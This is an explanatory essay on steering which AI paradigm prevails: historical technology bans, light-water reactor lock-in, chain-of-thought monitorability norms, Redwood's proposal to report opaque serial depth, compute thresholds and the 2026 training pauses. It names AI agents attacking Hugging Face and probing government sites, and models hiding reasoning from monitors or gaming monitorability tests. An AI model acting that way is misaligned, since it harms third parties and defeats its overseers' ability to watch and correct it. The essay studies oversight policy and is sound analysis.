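Safety research can also advance the technology it is meant to make safer. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew money into language models. Steven Byrnes tries to limit this problem by studying the brain circuits behind social instincts instead of the cortex's learning algorithm. Even so, if his work led to a good reward function, brain-like AGI would become more attractive to build.

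The most common objection is that others will build whatever one developer gives up. Nielsen replies that a lock on a door is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He thinks public opposition to nuclear power has probably stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor just by making them expensive to develop.

### Which bans have held

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews many attempts to restrict technologies. None of the bans was watertight, but some worked much better than others.

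| Restriction | Result | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on encryption, 1990s | Largely failed | Code is easy to copy and send abroad |
| US ban on federal money for embryo research, 1996 | Research continued | Private and state money replaced it |
| Treaty against blinding lasers, 1995 | Mostly held | Little interest in such weapons |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning | Held | Very little demand |
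| Limits on nuclear weapons | Slowed their spread | Rare materials, complex engineering and political pressure |

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides on the ban and enforces it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to do so.

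Demand for powerful AI will be high under any paradigm, so steering the choice depends largely on whether governments can monitor the facilities each paradigm needs. Governments can see the data centres that train the largest language models, and only a few companies can afford them. A ban on latent reasoning would be harder to enforce, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its models reason in words or vectors. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI could train on a single gaming chip, a ban on it would be hard to enforce for the same reason as controls on encryption, which people can run on ordinary computers.

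### How a submarine reactor became the standard

Nuclear power shows how a design can become dominant before anyone has properly compared it with the alternatives. Most power reactors use ordinary ("light") water as a coolant. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for its submarines, although other designs had a better reputation.

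The Navy did choose its reactor deliberately, after comparing pressurised water with helium-cooled and sodium-cooled designs (Idaho National Laboratory, 2021). It wanted a reactor that was quiet, shock-resistant, simple for sailors to operate and able to run for years without refuelling. These requirements have little bearing on which reactor makes the cheapest electricity on land. But the government then had the Navy's team lead construction of the first purely commercial plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying power in December 1957 (Naval Submarine League).

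Electricity companies soon ordered many more light water reactors. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) explains that reliable cost figures for the earliest commercial plants appeared only after customers had ordered most of the existing plants. Competition therefore had little chance to separate good designs from bad ones.

Giving up a design is much easier when the alternative is about as good, as it was when the United States later turned away from breeder reactors for safety reasons. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel and cut back work on breeders, because plutonium from such fuel could help other countries make bombs. France went ahead and started a large breeder in the 1980s, but breeders still didn't become common, mainly because they were expensive and uranium stayed cheap.

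The Navy's example suggests that a demanding early customer can steer a technology more easily than a late ban can. A government could refuse to buy AI whose reasoning its auditors can't read. It would have less influence than the Navy did, because AI companies already have huge private markets. Armed forces might also care more about speed than about readable reasoning.

### Funding and secrecy

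Governments can also pay for research on safer paradigms. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has far less money than Yann LeCun's company alone, but public money can support work that no investor would fund, such as research on social instincts. But governments don't always favour safer paradigms. Britain's Sovereign AI fund has invested in David Silver's company, whose agents would learn mainly from reward.

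Researchers could also keep dangerous methods secret. Sandberg reports that US secrecy orders on patents reduced later inventions based on those patents, even after the government lifted the orders. For AI, secrecy would have to start early. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says that the looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra resembles one that researchers had published in 2025. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out that a company has adopted a dangerous method.

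### What developers have agreed

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by around forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, called the ability to read a model's chain of thought a fragile opportunity. It asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect that ability. People on both sides of the later dispute over Astra had worked on the paper (TNW, 2026).

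An industry association then proposed more specific norms in the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published in January. The Forum recommends that developers:

- publish tests of how well overseers can monitor their models;
- avoid training the chain of thought to look nice;
- prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods give similar insight;
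- use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

The norms on training and architecture apply only "all else equal", and the Forum says other considerations may override its recommendations. It suggests that a developer might give up a slight gain in ability if it would make the reasoning much less legible, but doesn't say what to do when the gain is large. OpenAI could therefore argue that Astra complies, since the model probably still needs written reasoning for very long problems.

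Competition makes such loose norms hard to keep. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both use readable designs and 9 if both use opaque ones, because opaque designs cause more accidents. If only one uses an opaque design, it earns 13 and the other earns 6. Each company does better with the opaque design whatever the other does, so both end up with 9. A penalty of more than 3 for using an opaque design would make the readable design the better choice. If the penalty is 4, inspectors have to catch opaque designs more than 75% of the time for it to have this effect.

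No leading developer seems to have made a binding promise about architecture. OpenAI says it has worked to preserve chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to avoid "a race into unmonitorability", as TNW reports. But in an essay quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Pachocki also writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls, a team to check them, external auditors and a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions no commitment on architecture among these measures.

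### Redwood's proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called for companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, meaning how much computation a model can do in a row without producing readable text. An outside evaluator would verify the figures without needing to see the designs, and could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. A company could also report the depth as a multiple of a public model's, which would reveal less about its own model.

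The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. Redwood argues for including prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built its products around it.

Companies could also compare a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with its score when it has to answer without a chain of thought. Suppose the score without a chain of thought has usually risen by 6 points for every 10-point rise in the overall score. If a new architecture raises the overall score by 5 points, the other score should rise by 3. A rise of 8 would suggest that the architecture mainly helps the model reason without writing out its steps.

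Depth alone doesn't show how hard a model is to monitor, so Redwood also wants companies to publish their other evidence on this. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and report publicly, perhaps every six months. Redwood has already tried this role in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, where it mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of a training mistake.

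Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that they are safe, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. It would disclose roughly how much research effort it puts into the risky designs. Redwood doesn't propose a maximum depth. A company could follow the whole proposal and still build an opaque model, but its customers, competitors and regulators would know that it had.

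Some people want a ban on latent reasoning, but they disagree about what it should cover. A limit based on architecture is easier to check before training, but it can miss other causes of poor monitorability. For example, Raschka points out that a larger model may need to write less of its reasoning, even without loops. A limit based on monitorability tests would cover both cases, but the tests may miss hidden reasoning. A commenter in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests using both limits. That seems sensible, since a limit on depth would still help if a model learned to do well on the tests.

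### When a new paradigm needs little compute

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models to supervise. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This threshold suits language models, whose abilities have grown with compute, but it could miss powerful models from a paradigm that needs less compute.

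| Training run | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² | 500 times below |
| Estimate for a human childhood | 3 × 10²³ | 33 times below |
| DeepMind's Chinchilla, 2022 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 17 times below |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Twice as high |

A thousand data-centre chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do 3 × 10²³ operations in about nine days. Lowering the threshold to that level would also cover models as weak as Chinchilla. Such a run would fall even further below the threshold in California's frontier AI law, which is 10²⁶ operations.

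European law has some other ways to cover these systems. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but only if it knows about the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it is trained with more than roughly 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A run of 3 × 10²³ operations could therefore still bring basic documentation duties, but Byrnes's guess falls below even the 10²³ threshold.

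The threshold will become less reliable even without a new paradigm. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers will close a 33-fold gap in just under two years. At the older estimate of 2.7-fold, closing it would take three and a half years.

Continual learning raises another problem, because training has no clear end. If a thousand copies each use 10¹⁵ operations a second and share everything they learn, together they will pass 10²⁵ operations after 116 days. Regulators would have to decide whether all of that computation counts as training one model.

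Compute could still limit how widely people use such a system. If each copy needs one data-centre chip, running a million copies takes a million chips, which is hard to hide. Controls on data centres could therefore limit large deployments of a compute-light AI, even if they didn't stop anyone from training the first copy. They would work less well if gaming chips were enough, since millions of people already own those.

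### Restricting the research itself

Some researchers therefore want limits on algorithms as well as chips. In 2025 a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

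Limiting chips alone could encourage the search for a paradigm that needs little compute, since researchers who can't run large experiments will look for methods that work well in small ones. This is the best argument for restricting research as well as chips. Sandberg also finds that researchers respond to bans more than criminals do, because most of them work openly and depend on funding and reputation.

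But restricting research would have serious drawbacks. The same discovery can make AI cheaper for hospitals and bring powerful AI closer, so officials would have to judge research before anyone knew its consequences. If the missing algorithm is in the cortex, they might have to restrict neuroscience that could help patients. Enforcement could require close surveillance of scientists, because an algorithm can fit in a short file.

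A ban could also stop the wrong people. Sandberg notes that drug laws greatly reduced research on banned drugs, while illegal production and use remained widespread. A ban on algorithm research might similarly stop the academics who would study its dangers, while a secret government project continued. Narrower rules, such as requiring a security review before publishing a large gain in efficiency, would disrupt research less but would also do less to keep dangerous advances from spreading.

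### Is it good to advance language models because the alternatives are worse?

Someone who thinks brain-like AGI would be more dangerous than language models might want language models to succeed first, since they learn from human behaviour, do much of their long reasoning in words and need data centres that governments can see. François Chollet complained that OpenAI's success had delayed other approaches, but people who fear those approaches would see the delay as a benefit.

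Byrnes rejects this strategy in *Foom & Doom 2*. He doubts that language models can become AGI. If they did, he expects they would invent the more dangerous paradigm, unless they were systematically wiser and better at cooperating than people. His main objection is that, to reach AGI, developers would probably have to remove what makes language models safe, by relying more on reward and letting the models keep learning.

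Ryan Greenblatt expects researchers to have weak versions of any new paradigm to study first. In reply to Byrnes, he pointed out that the field's earlier move from agents such as MuZero to language models caused no large jump in benchmark scores.

An invented example shows how much Byrnes's second objection matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if language models reach powerful AI first and 50% if brain-like AGI does. Making language models 5 percentage points more likely to come first then lowers the total risk by 2 points. Now suppose that, if language models come first and cause no catastrophe, there is a 50% chance that they build brain-like AGI, with the same 50% risk. The total risk if language models come first rises to 32.5%, and the same 5-point shift lowers the total risk by less than 1 point. Losing a year of safety research could easily outweigh that benefit.

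Extra support for language models also changes little when companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and the new data centres could be used to build a more dangerous successor. People who prefer language models would therefore probably do more good by preserving what makes them safer than by speeding up their development. A company can help preserve that safety by keeping its models' reasoning in words.

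### What the pauses of 2026 changed

In summer 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the two leading American developers paused some of their reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI stopped the RL that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

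The pauses don't seem to have changed anyone's choice of paradigm. They concerned how safely the companies could train and run their agents, and neither company announced that it would rely less on reward or give up a type of architecture. A two-week pause can give engineers time to repair a training environment, but hardly enough to develop a different way of building AI.

A much longer pause could affect the choice of paradigm, but not necessarily for the better. If it stopped only the largest training runs, researchers at the leading companies would have more time for small experiments, and smaller companies working on other paradigms could catch up. If it also covered powerful new methods at any scale, it would give safety researchers more time, but regulators would face all the difficulties of restricting research.

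By mid-September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Their companies and Google were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces that idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A test just before release comes too late to influence the choice of paradigm, because the company has already paid to develop and train the model. The proposed body could have more influence if it also collected the reports on prototypes that Redwood wants.
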